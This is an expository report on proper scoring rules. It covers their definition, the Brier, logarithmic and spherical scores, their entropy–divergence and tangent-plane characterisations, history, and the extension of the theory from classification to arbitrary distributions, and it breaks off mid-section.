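# Proper scoring rules for arbitrary distributions

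## What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability distribution, stated in advance, against the outcome that occurs. The rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. The idea came from weather forecasting around 1950. Economists and psychologists later used proper scoring rules to elicit honest opinions from experts, and statisticians used them to compare forecasting methods. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's 2025 review of the mathematics, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting site Metaculus grades its users with the logarithmic score, and its rival Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Machine learning also uses proper scoring rules, often under other names. For example, the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers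 is the logarithmic score.

Some authors treat the score as a reward and others as a loss. This report follows most recent work in treating it as a loss, so lower scores are better.

### A forecaster who pays for errors

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7. She must state a probability p, which need not be 0.7, and tomorrow she will receive a penalty that depends on p and on whether it rains. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

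Take the Brier loss, (p − y)², as the charge. She pays (1 − p)² if rain comes and p² if it stays dry, so by her own lights the expected charge is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero only at p = 0.7. Her average penalty is 0.21 if she states 0.7, 0.25 if she states 0.5, and 0.30 if she states 1.

Absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper because it can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. If the forecaster believes that y = 1 with probability 0.7, the expected error of reporting p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected error. The forecasts therefore reveal only which side of one half the forecaster's belief is on. This happens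 because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of a 0-or-1 outcome that has probability 0.7 of being 1 is 1.

### The definition

Four ingredients go into the general definition. The outcome space is the set of things that can happen: rain or no rain, any real number, any image of a certain size. The predicted distribution P spreads probability over that set. The scoring rule S(P,y) is the loss for having predicted P when y occurs. And the expected score S(P,Q) is the average of S(P,y) when outcomes follow a distribution Q. A scoring rule is proper if

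S(Q,Q) ≤ S(P,Q) for every P and Q in the allowed class,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

Waghmare and Ziegel fix the allowed class of distributions in advance. They require the class to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and the expected scores to exist, though they may be infinite. A score can be proper on one class but not on a larger one, so a claim that a score is proper is incomplete without the class.

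Q can be either the forecaster's belief or the process that generates the data. In the first case, the inequality means that forecasters can do no better on average than to report what they believe. In the second, it means that no forecast beats the correct one on average. Lindgren (2026) writes in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that a proper score "does not reward cheating", because overstating or understating the uncertainty brings no gain on average. Lindgren grants the objection that no "true" distribution exists for tomorrow's weather, and keeps Q as a theoretical construct, the forecast of an ideal observer whose uncertainty is right for the information available.

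Propriety without strictness is a weak requirement. A rule that always gives a score of 5 is proper, since no report does better than the honest one, but it is useless. Whether squared error is strictly proper depends on the outcome space. For a real-valued outcome such as temperature, it scores a forecast by the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean. Lindgren calculates the expected score as the variance of Q plus the squared difference between the means of P and Q. This is lowest whenever P has the right mean, regardless of its spread. A forecaster could therefore give the correct mean temperature with far too narrow a range and still get the best expected score, so squared error is proper but not strictly proper for temperature. It is strictly proper for rain, where it is the Brier loss, because the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome determines the whole distribution.

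### Entropy and divergence

The expected Brier loss in the rain example came apart into 0.21, which the forecaster cannot avoid, and (p − 0.7)², which she can. Every proper score splits this way as long as the unavoidable part is finite:

S(P,Q) = H(Q) + d(P,Q).

The entropy H(Q) = S(Q,Q) is the expected score of a perfect prediction. The divergence d(P,Q) is the extra loss from predicting P when the truth is Q. A scoring rule is proper if the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only at P = Q. For the binary Brier loss with true probability q, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)².

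Entropy is always concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the entropies of its parts. Suppose tomorrow's chance of rain is 0.5 or 0.9, each equally likely. A forecaster who knows which case applies has an expected loss of 0.25 or 0.09, which averages 0.17. Without that knowledge, the best forecast is 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.21. The proof for a general proper score uses the same reasoning, since a single forecast for the mixture can do no better on average than a separate honest forecast for each part. This property also gives a way to construct proper scores from concave functions, which is part of the theory for finite outcomes.

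In practice Q is unknown, so a forecaster's average score estimates only the sum of the entropy and the divergence. When two forecasters face the same events, the entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their average scores estimates the difference between their divergences. When they face different events, the entropies can differ, so a lower average loss doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who says 0.02 every morning has an expected Brier loss of about 0.02, while someone who always reports the true probability in a wetter place might have one of 0.21.

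Multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change the forecaster's incentives. Neither does adding a term that depends only on the outcome, because the forecaster has no influence over that term. Waghmare and Ziegel call scores that differ only in these ways equivalent. Much of the apparent disagreement between textbooks over formulas comes from these differences and from the choice of sign.

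### Three scores for several classes

With more than two possible outcomes, the prediction p is a list of probabilities pⱼ, one per class, that sum to 1. The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores are three of the most popular choices (Bickel, 2007, *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*). In the table, q is the true list of probabilities, y is the class that occurs, p·q is the sum of the products pⱼqⱼ, and ‖p‖ is the length of p as a vector, the square root of the sum of the squared pⱼ.

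| Score | Loss S(p,y) | Entropy H(q) | Divergence d(p,q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (quadratic) | 1 − 2p_y + ‖p‖² | 1 − ‖q‖² | ‖p − q‖² |
| Logarithmic | −log p_y | −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ | Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) |
| Spherical | −p_y/‖p‖ | −‖q‖ | ‖q‖ − p·q/‖p‖ |

The Brier loss here adds up the squared differences between each class's stated probability and its outcome (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the rest). With two classes, both differences have the same size, so the sum is twice the (p − y)² of the rain example.

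All three are strictly proper, and the divergence column shows why. For the Brier score, the divergence is a squared distance, which is zero only when p and q are equal. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative because of the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, applied to each ratio pⱼ/qⱼ. For the spherical score, it is ‖q‖ times one minus the cosine of the angle between p and q. This is zero only when p and q point the same way, in which case they are equal because both sum to 1.

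Proper scoring rules can still disagree about which of two forecasts is better. Suppose there are three classes, and Anna gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, while Ben gives them 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If class one occurs, Anna's logarithmic loss is lower, 0.69 against 0.73, because she gave the correct class more probability. But her Brier loss is higher, 0.50 against about 0.41, because she put so much on a single wrong class. The spherical score also favours Ben. Bickel points out that students whose exams are graded this way are likely to find such a result unfair.

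### Where the condition came from

Propriety began as a response to a complaint about how meteorologists graded one another. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau described forecasters who found it easier to study the grading formula than the weather. They could either ignore the formula or choose forecasts that would score well under it, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed asking for probabilities and grading them with the sum of squared gaps in the table above, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones.

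In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain have an average score of 0.19, and rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have scored 0.42 by saying 0.3 every time, or 0.44 by saying 0.2. Brier showed more generally that among forecasts that repeat the same numbers on every occasion, the observed class frequencies score best. This is the propriety inequality with the observed frequencies in the role of Q. The same algebra covers a forecaster's beliefs, but Brier did not present the condition as a requirement that other losses might also have to meet. He wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system with only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". The Bureau had already been trying the score on six-hour precipitation forecasts for several months. Brier attributed the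 early grumbling mostly to misunderstanding, or to forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

The logarithmic score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of propriety as people understand it today. McCarthy (1981) described the problem in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he stated and the weather that followed. The first problem is to get him to reveal his actual subjective probabilities, which "puts a certain requirement on the payoff rule", now called propriety. McCarthy had also asked how to make the weatherman run the experiments that the client would have chosen, given what they cost the weatherman. The solution amounts to selling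 him the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy also recalled that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the paper that affected the case of just two kinds of weather, but that he himself "had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue".

Honesty minimises the expected loss under a proper scoring rule, but paying people by their scores adds the assumption that they value money in proportion to the amount, which they may not. Bickel reviews how, under quadratic scoring, risk-averse forecasters shade their reports towards equal probabilities and risk-seeking ones towards 0 or 1. The effect can be large. In a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler, a forecaster who believes 0.9 does best to report about 0.64. Bickel's own analysis covers many more conditions and finds the deviation minor in many of them. When utility is exponential,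 the deviation is smallest for the logarithmic score. If the person's utility function is known, passing the payments through its inverse removes the distortion. The problem does not arise for a training algorithm that minimises an average loss, because the average is its objective.

### One axiom, many scores

Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification*, calls the definition of proper scores axiomatic, and attributes to this their easy extension from classification to regression and to distributions over images, audio or text. The definition is axiomatic in that it gives no formula and requires only that the truth attain the lowest expected loss. The expected loss must exist, but there can be infinitely many outcomes, and they need not be things one can order, add or measure distances between. Waghmare and Ziegel list proper scores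 for directions on a circle, points on a sphere, random patterns of points and whole trajectories. The definition does not provide a computable score for a given kind of outcome, and finding one for images or text is hard.

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, even for a coin toss. For example, adding the Brier score to any positive multiple of the logarithmic score gives another strictly proper score. Choosing a single rule therefore requires a criterion beyond strict propriety.

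One such demand, which statisticians call locality, is that the loss should depend only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Bickel cites a 1966 proof by Shuford and colleagues that with more than two classes the logarithmic score is the only proper score of this kind (up to the harmless changes described earlier). A short argument shows why, at least for smooth losses. Suppose the loss is f(p_y). For the honest report to minimise the expected loss Σ qⱼ f(pⱼ) among lists that sum to 1, moving a small amount of probability from one class to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order at p = q. So qⱼ f′(qⱼ) must be the same for every class. With three or more classes, any two probabilities that sum to less than 1 can appear in the same list, so x f′(x) must be constant for all x between 0 and 1. The solutions are −c log x plus a constant. With two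 classes, the condition relates x only to 1 − x, so many functions satisfy it. Locality is also no restriction in that case, because the probability of one class determines that of the other.

In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) sought a way to compare the predictive success of rival theories in experimental economics, and proved that four properties together determine the quadratic score up to a positive linear transformation. The most telling is the one Selten called neutrality, which requires the divergence to stay the same when prediction and truth are swapped. The Brier score has this property, so predicting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5 adds the same expected penalty as predicting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, the added penalties are 0.51 and 0.37 respectively. Symmetry has some appeal for a referee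 who does not know which of two theories is right and wants to favour neither, but much less for someone who relies on the forecasts and for whom misplaced confidence is the worse mistake.

*A Characterization for the Spherical Scoring Rule* (Jose, 2009) gives an axiomatic characterisation of the spherical score and some new geometric interpretations. Friedman proposed that a good score should also encourage reports close to the forecaster's beliefs, as measured by some distance. Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical scores do this and conjectured that the logarithmic score does not do so for any distance. According to Bickel, Nau replied that the extra condition adds only a kind of transitivity among distributions, which is hard to justify.

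These additional axioms can conflict. With three or more classes, no proper score is both local and neutral, because the only local proper score is the logarithmic score, which is not symmetric. Propriety differs from the other axioms because a loss that violates it rewards someone, in some situation, for reporting what they do not believe. Locality and neutrality express preferences about which errors to penalize more, and reasonable people can disagree about those.

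### From one distribution to a model with inputs

A predictive model takes an input x, such as this morning's pressure and humidity, and returns a distribution Pˣ for the outcome. Each input has its own true conditional distribution Qˣ, but the data typically contain only one outcome for each input, so we never observe Qˣ.

A strictly proper score is enough to recover the conditional distribution of the outcome given the input. When the score is averaged over random input–outcome pairs, the pairs that share an input x have expected score S(Pˣ,Qˣ), which is lowest only when Pˣ = Qˣ. If the model can output any distribution for each input, the overall average is therefore lowest when it predicts the correct conditional distribution everywhere, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Waghmare and Ziegel state as a theorem that a score has this recovery property for all input–outcome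 pairs exactly when it is strictly proper. They compare such scores to squared error, which recovers the conditional mean in the same way.

Suppose half of all mornings are overcast, with a 0.7 chance of rain, and half are clear, with a 0.1 chance. The correct model has an average Brier loss of 0.15, the mean of the entropies 0.21 and 0.09. A model that always predicts 0.4 matches the overall frequency of rain, but its loss is 0.24. The additional 0.09 is its average divergence from the two conditional probabilities. The model that minimizes average absolute error instead predicts 1 on every overcast morning and 0 on every clear one.

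The theorem concerns the average score over the whole population, but training uses a finite sample. Lindgren shows the difference in a small simulation. He fitted a model of the correct form to 20 simulated observations and scored it with a proper score based on the predicted mean and variance, where lower scores are better. On those 20 observations, the fitted model scored 0.943 and the true model scored 1.002, because the fitted model had adapted to noise in the sample. On 2,000 fresh observations, the fitted model scored 1.510 and the true model scored 1.082.

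## The theory for classification and regression, and why it stayed there

Every proper score has a concave entropy. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, essentially every concave function of the outcome probabilities is also the entropy of a proper score, and a simple recipe turns the function into the score. Waghmare and Ziegel trace this result to McCarthy's 1956 paper and a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. The result reduces finding a proper score to choosing a concave function, and much of the later work on loss functions in machine learning starts from it.

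### Scores as tangent planes

Suppose there are n outcomes, and let eⱼ be the forecast that puts probability 1 on outcome j. These n forecasts are the corners of the set of probability vectors, which for three outcomes is a triangle. A vector h is a supergradient of a concave function H at p if

H(p) + h·(q − p) ≥ H(q) for every probability vector q.

As a function of q, the left-hand side is a plane that touches H at p and lies nowhere below it. If H is smooth at p, the only such plane is the tangent plane. At a kink there are many. The theorem states that a score is proper exactly when there is a concave function H, with a supergradient hₚ at each p, for which

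S(p,j) = H(p) + hₚ·(eⱼ − p).

The loss for outcome j is the height of the touching plane at corner j. The proof below assumes that all losses are finite, but the logarithmic loss is infinite when an event that was given probability 0 occurs. The touching plane is then vertical, and that case needs separate treatment.

One direction of the proof starts with a proper score. For a fixed forecast p, the expected score S(p,q) = Σ qⱼS(p,j) is linear in q, so its graph is a plane. At q = p the height of this plane is the entropy H(p). At every other q, propriety gives S(p,q) ≥ H(q), so the plane touches H at p and never falls below it. H is therefore the minimum of these planes over all forecasts, which makes it concave. The plane for p has height S(p,j) at corner j, as the formula requires, and the vector of losses S(p,1), …, S(p,n) serves as hₚ.

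For the other direction, start with a concave H, choose a touching plane at each p, and define S by the formula. Averaging over outcomes with probabilities q replaces eⱼ by q, so

S(p,q) = H(p) + hₚ·(q − p) ≥ H(q).

The inequality is the definition of a supergradient. When p = q the middle expression equals H(q), so the honest forecast attains the minimum.

The score is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, meaning that its graph contains no straight segment. If the plane for p also touches H at another point q, then H must coincide with the plane between p and q, because a concave function can't fall below the line joining two points on its graph, and H never rises above the plane. Conversely, if H is straight between two points, the plane for their midpoint touches H at both ends, so forecasting the midpoint there gives the same expected score as the honest forecast.

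The divergence d(p,q) is the vertical gap at q between the plane for p and the entropy. In the optimization literature, this gap is called the Bregman divergence of the convex function −H.

With two outcomes, H is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and the recipe needs only its slope H′:

S(p,1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) and S(p,0) = H(p) − pH′(p).

The Brier loss comes from H(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. If the event happens, the loss is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)². If it does not, the loss is p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p². For a forecast of 0.7, the tangent touches the curve at height 0.21 and has slope −0.4, so its height is 0.09 at probability 1 and 0.49 at probability 0. If the true probability is 0.5, the expected loss is the tangent's height there, 0.29. This is 0.04 above the curve's height of 0.25, and the difference equals the squared error in the forecast probability.

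### Binary scores as averages over decisions

People often want a probability to help them decide something. Suppose a road crew must choose whether to salt the roads tonight. Salting when no frost comes costs c, and not salting when frost comes costs 1 − c, in units chosen so that the two costs sum to 1. If the probability of frost is q, salting has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and not salting has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The crew should salt when q is greater than c, so the cost c is also the decision threshold.

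A crew that acts on a forecast p loses 1 − c if frost comes and p ≤ c, loses c if no frost comes and p > c, and loses nothing otherwise. This loss, L_c(p,y), is proper because an honest forecast leads to the best decision, but it is not strictly proper because any other forecast on the same side of c leads to the same decision.

Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, proved that essentially every proper score for a binary event is a mixture of these losses over all thresholds:

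S(p,y) = ∫ L_c(p,y) ω(c) dc, with ω(c) ≥ 0.

For smooth scores the proof takes a few lines. The honest report q minimizes the expected loss, so the derivative there must vanish: qS′(q,1) + (1 − q)S′(q,0) = 0. It follows that S′(q,0)/q equals −S′(q,1)/(1 − q). Call this common value ω(q). The derivative of the expected loss at any report p is then (p − q)ω(p), so ω cannot be negative, or moving away from the truth would lower the loss. Integrating gives, up to constants,

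S(p,0) = ∫₀ᵖ c ω(c) dc and S(p,1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) ω(c) dc.

The first integral adds up the losses of everyone with a threshold below p, who acted needlessly. The second adds up the losses of everyone with a threshold above p, who failed to act when they should have. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein uses the theorem to interpret the inaccuracy of a belief as the loss one should expect from acting on it, averaged over the decisions one might face. Philosophers who study the accuracy of beliefs use the same mathematics as forecasters. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives them an accessible proof under restrictive assumptions.

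The weight ω(c) also equals −H″(c), the curvature of the entropy with its sign reversed. The table gives it for four losses.

| Score | Entropy H(p) | Loss if the event happens | Weight on threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)² | 2 |
| Logarithmic | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | −log p | 1/(c(1 − c)) |
| Boosting | 2√(p(1 − p)) | √((1 − p)/p) | ½(c(1 − c))^(−3/2) |
| Misclassification | min(p, 1 − p) | 1 if p ≤ ½, otherwise 0 | all on c = ½ |

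The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.01 as on one of 0.5, and the boosting score about 127 times as much. Misclassification error, the usual measure of a classifier's accuracy, corresponds to a single decision with equal costs, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

### Aiming a loss at the decisions that matter

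Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, applied this theory to losses already used in machine learning. They derived the boosting score in the table from the exponential loss of boosting, which builds a strong classifier by adding up many weak ones. Because this loss puts so much weight on extreme thresholds, they suspected that boosting works well despite its loss. They also noted that two standard criteria for growing decision trees, the Gini index and entropy, are the entropies of the Brier and logarithmic scores.

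Their main practical proposal was to choose the weight function to suit the task. If the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data, this choice hardly matters, because the true probabilities minimize every strictly proper score. A model that is too simple must get some probabilities wrong, and the weight function determines where it errs.

Buja and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti. Each case is a point in a square, and its probability of belonging to class 1 depends only on its direction from one corner. The ideal boundary between the classes is therefore a straight line from that corner, at a different angle for each threshold. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve, so its boundaries for different thresholds are always parallel. Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and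 fitted such a model with the logarithmic loss. Its boundary for a threshold of 0.3 ran in the wrong direction, almost parallel to the boundary for 0.5. When they concentrated the weight near 0.3, the same kind of model came close to the correct boundary. Hand and Vinciotti had achieved this by giving more weight during fitting to cases with estimated probabilities near the threshold. Buja and colleagues showed that this procedure minimizes a proper score with a bell-shaped weight function.

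They then tried the method on 724 medical records from a diabetes data set. They randomly split the records 400 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and used ordinary logistic regression on half of the splits and a loss aimed at high probabilities on the other half. The tailored loss led to significantly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95. The improvement was borderline at 0.90, and at 0.50 the tailored loss did slightly worse. All 400 splits reuse the same records, so the result is weak evidence about other data, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

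Tailoring a loss can make it harder to minimize. A loss is easiest to minimize if it is convex in the model's raw output, since any local minimum is then a global one. In logistic regression, the logarithmic loss is convex in this sense, but the tailored losses generally are not, and even the Brier loss is not.

### From two classes to many

A classifier's raw outputs are usually unrestricted real numbers, and a function called a link relates them to probabilities. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) studies losses that combine a proper score with a link. The proper score determines which probabilities are optimal. The link only relabels them, though the choice of link can make the optimum easier or harder to find.

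Every smooth, strictly proper score has a canonical link that makes the combined loss convex. For two classes, this link sets the raw output to v = −H′(p). The slope of v in p is then ω(p), and the slope of S(p,1) is −(1 − p)ω(p), so the loss changes with v at the rate −(1 − p) when the event happens. When the event does not happen, the rate is p. Both rates increase with p, and p increases with v, so the loss is convex in v. For the logarithmic score, v is log(p/(1 − p)), the standard choice in logistic regression. With more classes, the canonical link for this score gives the softmax function, which neural classifiers use to convert raw outputs into probabilities. For the Brier score, v is 2p − 1, so the canonical link restricts the model's output to values between −1 and 1.

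Schervish's representation does not extend in any useful form to three or more classes. For two classes, the basic entropies are tents, one for each threshold c, which rise in a straight line to a peak at c and then fall in a straight line. Every concave curve that is zero at both ends is a mixture of these tents. With three classes, the entropy is a surface over a triangle, and the basic surfaces, meaning those that are not mixtures of different surfaces, come arbitrarily close to every possible entropy. Williamson and colleagues concluded that no small family of simple losses can generate all the others. The designer of a multiclass loss can still choose a concave entropy and take its tangent planes, but can no longer interpret the loss as assigning a weight to each decision.

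Another approach starts from the losses. A forecast for n classes has n possible losses, one for each outcome, which form a point in n-dimensional space. For the binary Brier score, the points ((1 − p)², p²) trace a curve that bends towards the origin, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The curve and all the points that are at least as bad for both outcomes form a convex region. When the true probability is 0.7, the best forecast is the point where the line 0.7x + 0.3y = c, moved outwards from the origin, first touches this region. They touch at (0.09, 0.49), the losses of a forecast of 0.7, where c = 0.21.

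*The Geometry of Losses* (Williamson, 2014) and *The Geometry and Calculus of Losses* (Williamson and Cranko, 2023) reverse this construction. They begin with a suitable convex set and define the loss for a forecast p as the point where a plane perpendicular to p first touches the set. A loss built this way is proper because the point of contact has the lowest expected loss under p of any point in the set. It is strictly proper exactly when the set has no flat parts on the relevant boundary. Operations that combine convex sets then combine proper losses into new ones, so a designer can move gradually from one loss to another without checking propriety each time. The shape of the set also matters in online prediction, where a learner combines the advice of several experts round by round. Bounds on the learner's excess loss depend on a constant of the loss function, which *The Geometry of Mixability*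 (Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson, 2023) relates to the curvature of the set's boundary.

### What squared error leaves out

Regression predicts a real number, so the forecast is not a finite list of probabilities. The most common regression loss, squared error, uses only the mean of the predicted distribution P, so it is proper but not strictly proper, as the temperature example showed.

The same failure is visible in the shape of the entropy, which for squared error is the variance of the true distribution Q. Mix two distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, giving the first a weight of λ, and the variance of the mixture is

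λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂ + λ(1 − λ)(m₁ − m₂)².

The last term makes the variance concave, but it is zero when the means are equal, so the entropy is linear between two distributions with the same mean. The tangent-plane argument also applies in this setting, so this linearity means that the score is not strictly proper.

Squared error becomes strictly proper if the forecasts and the truth can differ only in location. For example, a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ² is determined by its mean m, and its logarithmic loss is (y − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Training a network on squared error is therefore the same as fitting the mean of a normal distribution with an assumed variance.

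A loss can target many summaries of a distribution besides the mean. Let T(P) be a summary of a distribution P, such as its median. Statisticians call T elicitable if there is a loss s(z,y) whose expected value, when y is drawn from P, is lowest only at z = T(P). Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median, provided the median is unique. Other quantiles and ratios of expectations are also elicitable. Any such loss gives a proper score for whole distributions, S(P,y) = s(T(P),y), because when y is drawn from Q, no z has a lower expected loss than T(Q). The score is usually not strictly proper, since many distributions share the same summary.

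This resolves an apparent conflict with the rain example, where absolute error was improper because it compared the outcome with the stated probability, 0.7. Comparing the outcome with the median of the forecast, which is 1, gives misclassification error, which is proper. Finocchiaro's doctoral thesis, *Designing Consistent and Convex Surrogates for General Prediction Tasks* (2022), notes more generally that choosing a loss amounts to choosing which summary of the data a model learns, and that people have often designed losses ad hoc, without checking that they target the intended summary.

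Some summaries, such as the variance, are not elicitable. If a loss elicited the variance, any value that was optimal for two distributions would also be optimal for their mixture, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under the two distributions. But a distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1 both have a variance of 0, while their equal mixture has a variance of 0.25.

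The mean and variance together, however, are elicitable. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, from a 1999 paper by Dawid and Sebastiani, uses both. For a forecast with mean μ and variance σ², it is

S(P,y) = (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ².

The first term penalizes errors relative to the stated variance. On its own it would reward large variances, which the second term penalizes. If the truth has mean m and variance v, the expected score is (v + (m − μ)²)/σ² + log σ², which is lowest at μ = m and σ² = v. Suppose the true variance is 4 and the forecast has the right mean. Stating the true variance gives an expected score of 2.39. Stating a variance of 1 raises it to 4, while stating a variance of 16 raises it only to 3.02, so the score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence by the same factor.

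*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) describes this score as an extension of squared error to regression with a predicted variance. It is equivalent to the logarithmic score of a normal distribution, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that it remains proper when the distributions are not normal. For outcomes with several components, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, but the score still uses only the forecast's mean and covariances. If a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a normal forecast with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 gets the best possible expected score, even though its density peaks at 5, which never occurs.

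### Why much of the theory stopped here

Finite probability vectors are easy to work with. An entropy is an ordinary function of several variables, it has a touching plane at every point away from the edges, and its gradient is a short list of numbers. Williamson and Cranko chose the finite case deliberately, noting that in functional analysis, too, Minkowski's study of finite-dimensional spaces came before the infinite-dimensional theory. For infinite dimensions, they refer to a 2021 work by Cranko. Convenience explains why researchers began with finite vectors but not fully why they stayed there, since statisticians had extended the main theorem to densities on the real line by 1971.

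Even for finitely many outcomes, much of the theory was still undeveloped, so researchers in this tradition could find open problems without turning to images or text. Williamson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that most of the two-class results they were extending had previously had no multiclass counterpart.

Computation is probably a stronger reason. A classifier reports a probability for every class, so its Brier, logarithmic and spherical losses are easy to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens. This number is finite, so the finite theorem applies, but the Brier loss includes the sum of the squared probabilities of all these passages, which are too many to list. The logarithmic loss needs only the probability of the passage that occurred, which a model that predicts one token at a time provides as a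 product. Many image generators do not provide even the probability of a single image. Gruber contrasts the probability vectors of classification with generative models that may return only samples from an implicit distribution of arbitrary complexity. For these models, knowing which scores are proper is of little use without a way to calculate one.

There was also little demand for a wider theory. Classification and regression were for a long time the main tasks of machine learning, and much of regression involved predicting only a mean. Gruber argues that most theory was developed for these two tasks and did not keep up with the rapid rise of generative models. Training language models did not require a new score, though, because predicting the next token is a classification problem with a large number of classes, and the ordinary logarithmic loss was enough. The lack of a wider theory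 matters more for evaluating whole passages or images, or for measuring how uncertain a model is about them.

### Was the general theory only mathematics?

In the thesis he defended in July 2025, Gruber writes that theoretical works with a more general notion of proper scores exist, but that they usually contain only mathematical results, without empirical evaluations to show how relevant and applicable the scores are. His examples are Hendrickson and Buehler's 1971 paper and a 2007 paper by Dawid. The corresponding sentence in the thesis's German summary specifies relevance to modern machine learning. The claim's accuracy depends heavily on that qualification, which is missing from the English version.

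Hendrickson and Buehler fit the description, since their extension of McCarthy's theorem from finite outcomes to densities on the real line was purely mathematical. Matheson and Winkler (1976) fit it less well, because they had the practical aim of eliciting people's subjective probabilities for use in decision models. They noted that the development of scoring rules had generally been limited to discrete distributions, much the same complaint that Gruber made almost half a century later, and they developed families of scores for continuous ones. One of these scores was the CRPS, which compares cumulative distributions and is now, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities. Eaton's kernel score of 1981 was another general construction, based on similarities between outcomes.

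Gneiting and Raftery gave the general theory its standard form in a 2004 technical report and then a 2007 article. They characterized strictly proper scores on general probability spaces and included examples and a case study of weather forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. Weather forecasters routinely run a physical model many times from slightly different starting points, treat the results as a sample from the predicted distribution, and score that sample against the weather that follows. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the CRPS is also common in wind and solar power forecasting, and that statisticians have used it since at least 2005 to fit models as well as to evaluate them. Gruber's claim, as a statement about proper scores in general, is therefore wrong for meteorology and much of statistics, at least where the outcome is a real number.

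Gruber acknowledges in the same thesis that people use these scores. He lists the CRPS in weather forecasting, a score based on density gradients in image generation, and a distance between samples that researchers use to train and test image generators. He argues that many who use such measures do not realize that they are proper scores. On his account, the field lacked a connection between the general theory and the experiments.

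The claim is more accurate for machine learning, especially for results about uncertainty. Bröcker's 2009 decomposition of proper scores into calibration and sharpness, now standard, covered only categorical forecasts until Gruber and Buettner extended it to arbitrary distributions in 2022. The geometric work on losses also fits the claim, because it is limited to finitely many classes and is purely theoretical. Williamson and Cranko state that their paper contains "no new algorithms and no experimental results".

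## The mathematics needed for arbitrary distributions

With a finite list of outcomes, a forecast is a vector of probabilities, an expected loss is a finite sum, and the slope of an entropy is a vector with one number per outcome. Each of these must be replaced when the outcomes are rainfall amounts, images or trajectories. The tangent-plane theorem still holds, with almost the same proof, but some questions that hardly matter for finite vectors become important, such as whether an entropy has a tangent plane at all.

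### Choosing the class of distributions

A forecast of tomorrow's rainfall might put probability 0.6 on no rain and spread the other 0.4 over positive amounts. The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p is the forecast's density and y is the observed amount. A density represents probability as area under a curve, and no curve has an area of 0.6 above the single point zero. The forecast therefore has no density in the ordinary sense, and its logarithmic score is undefined.

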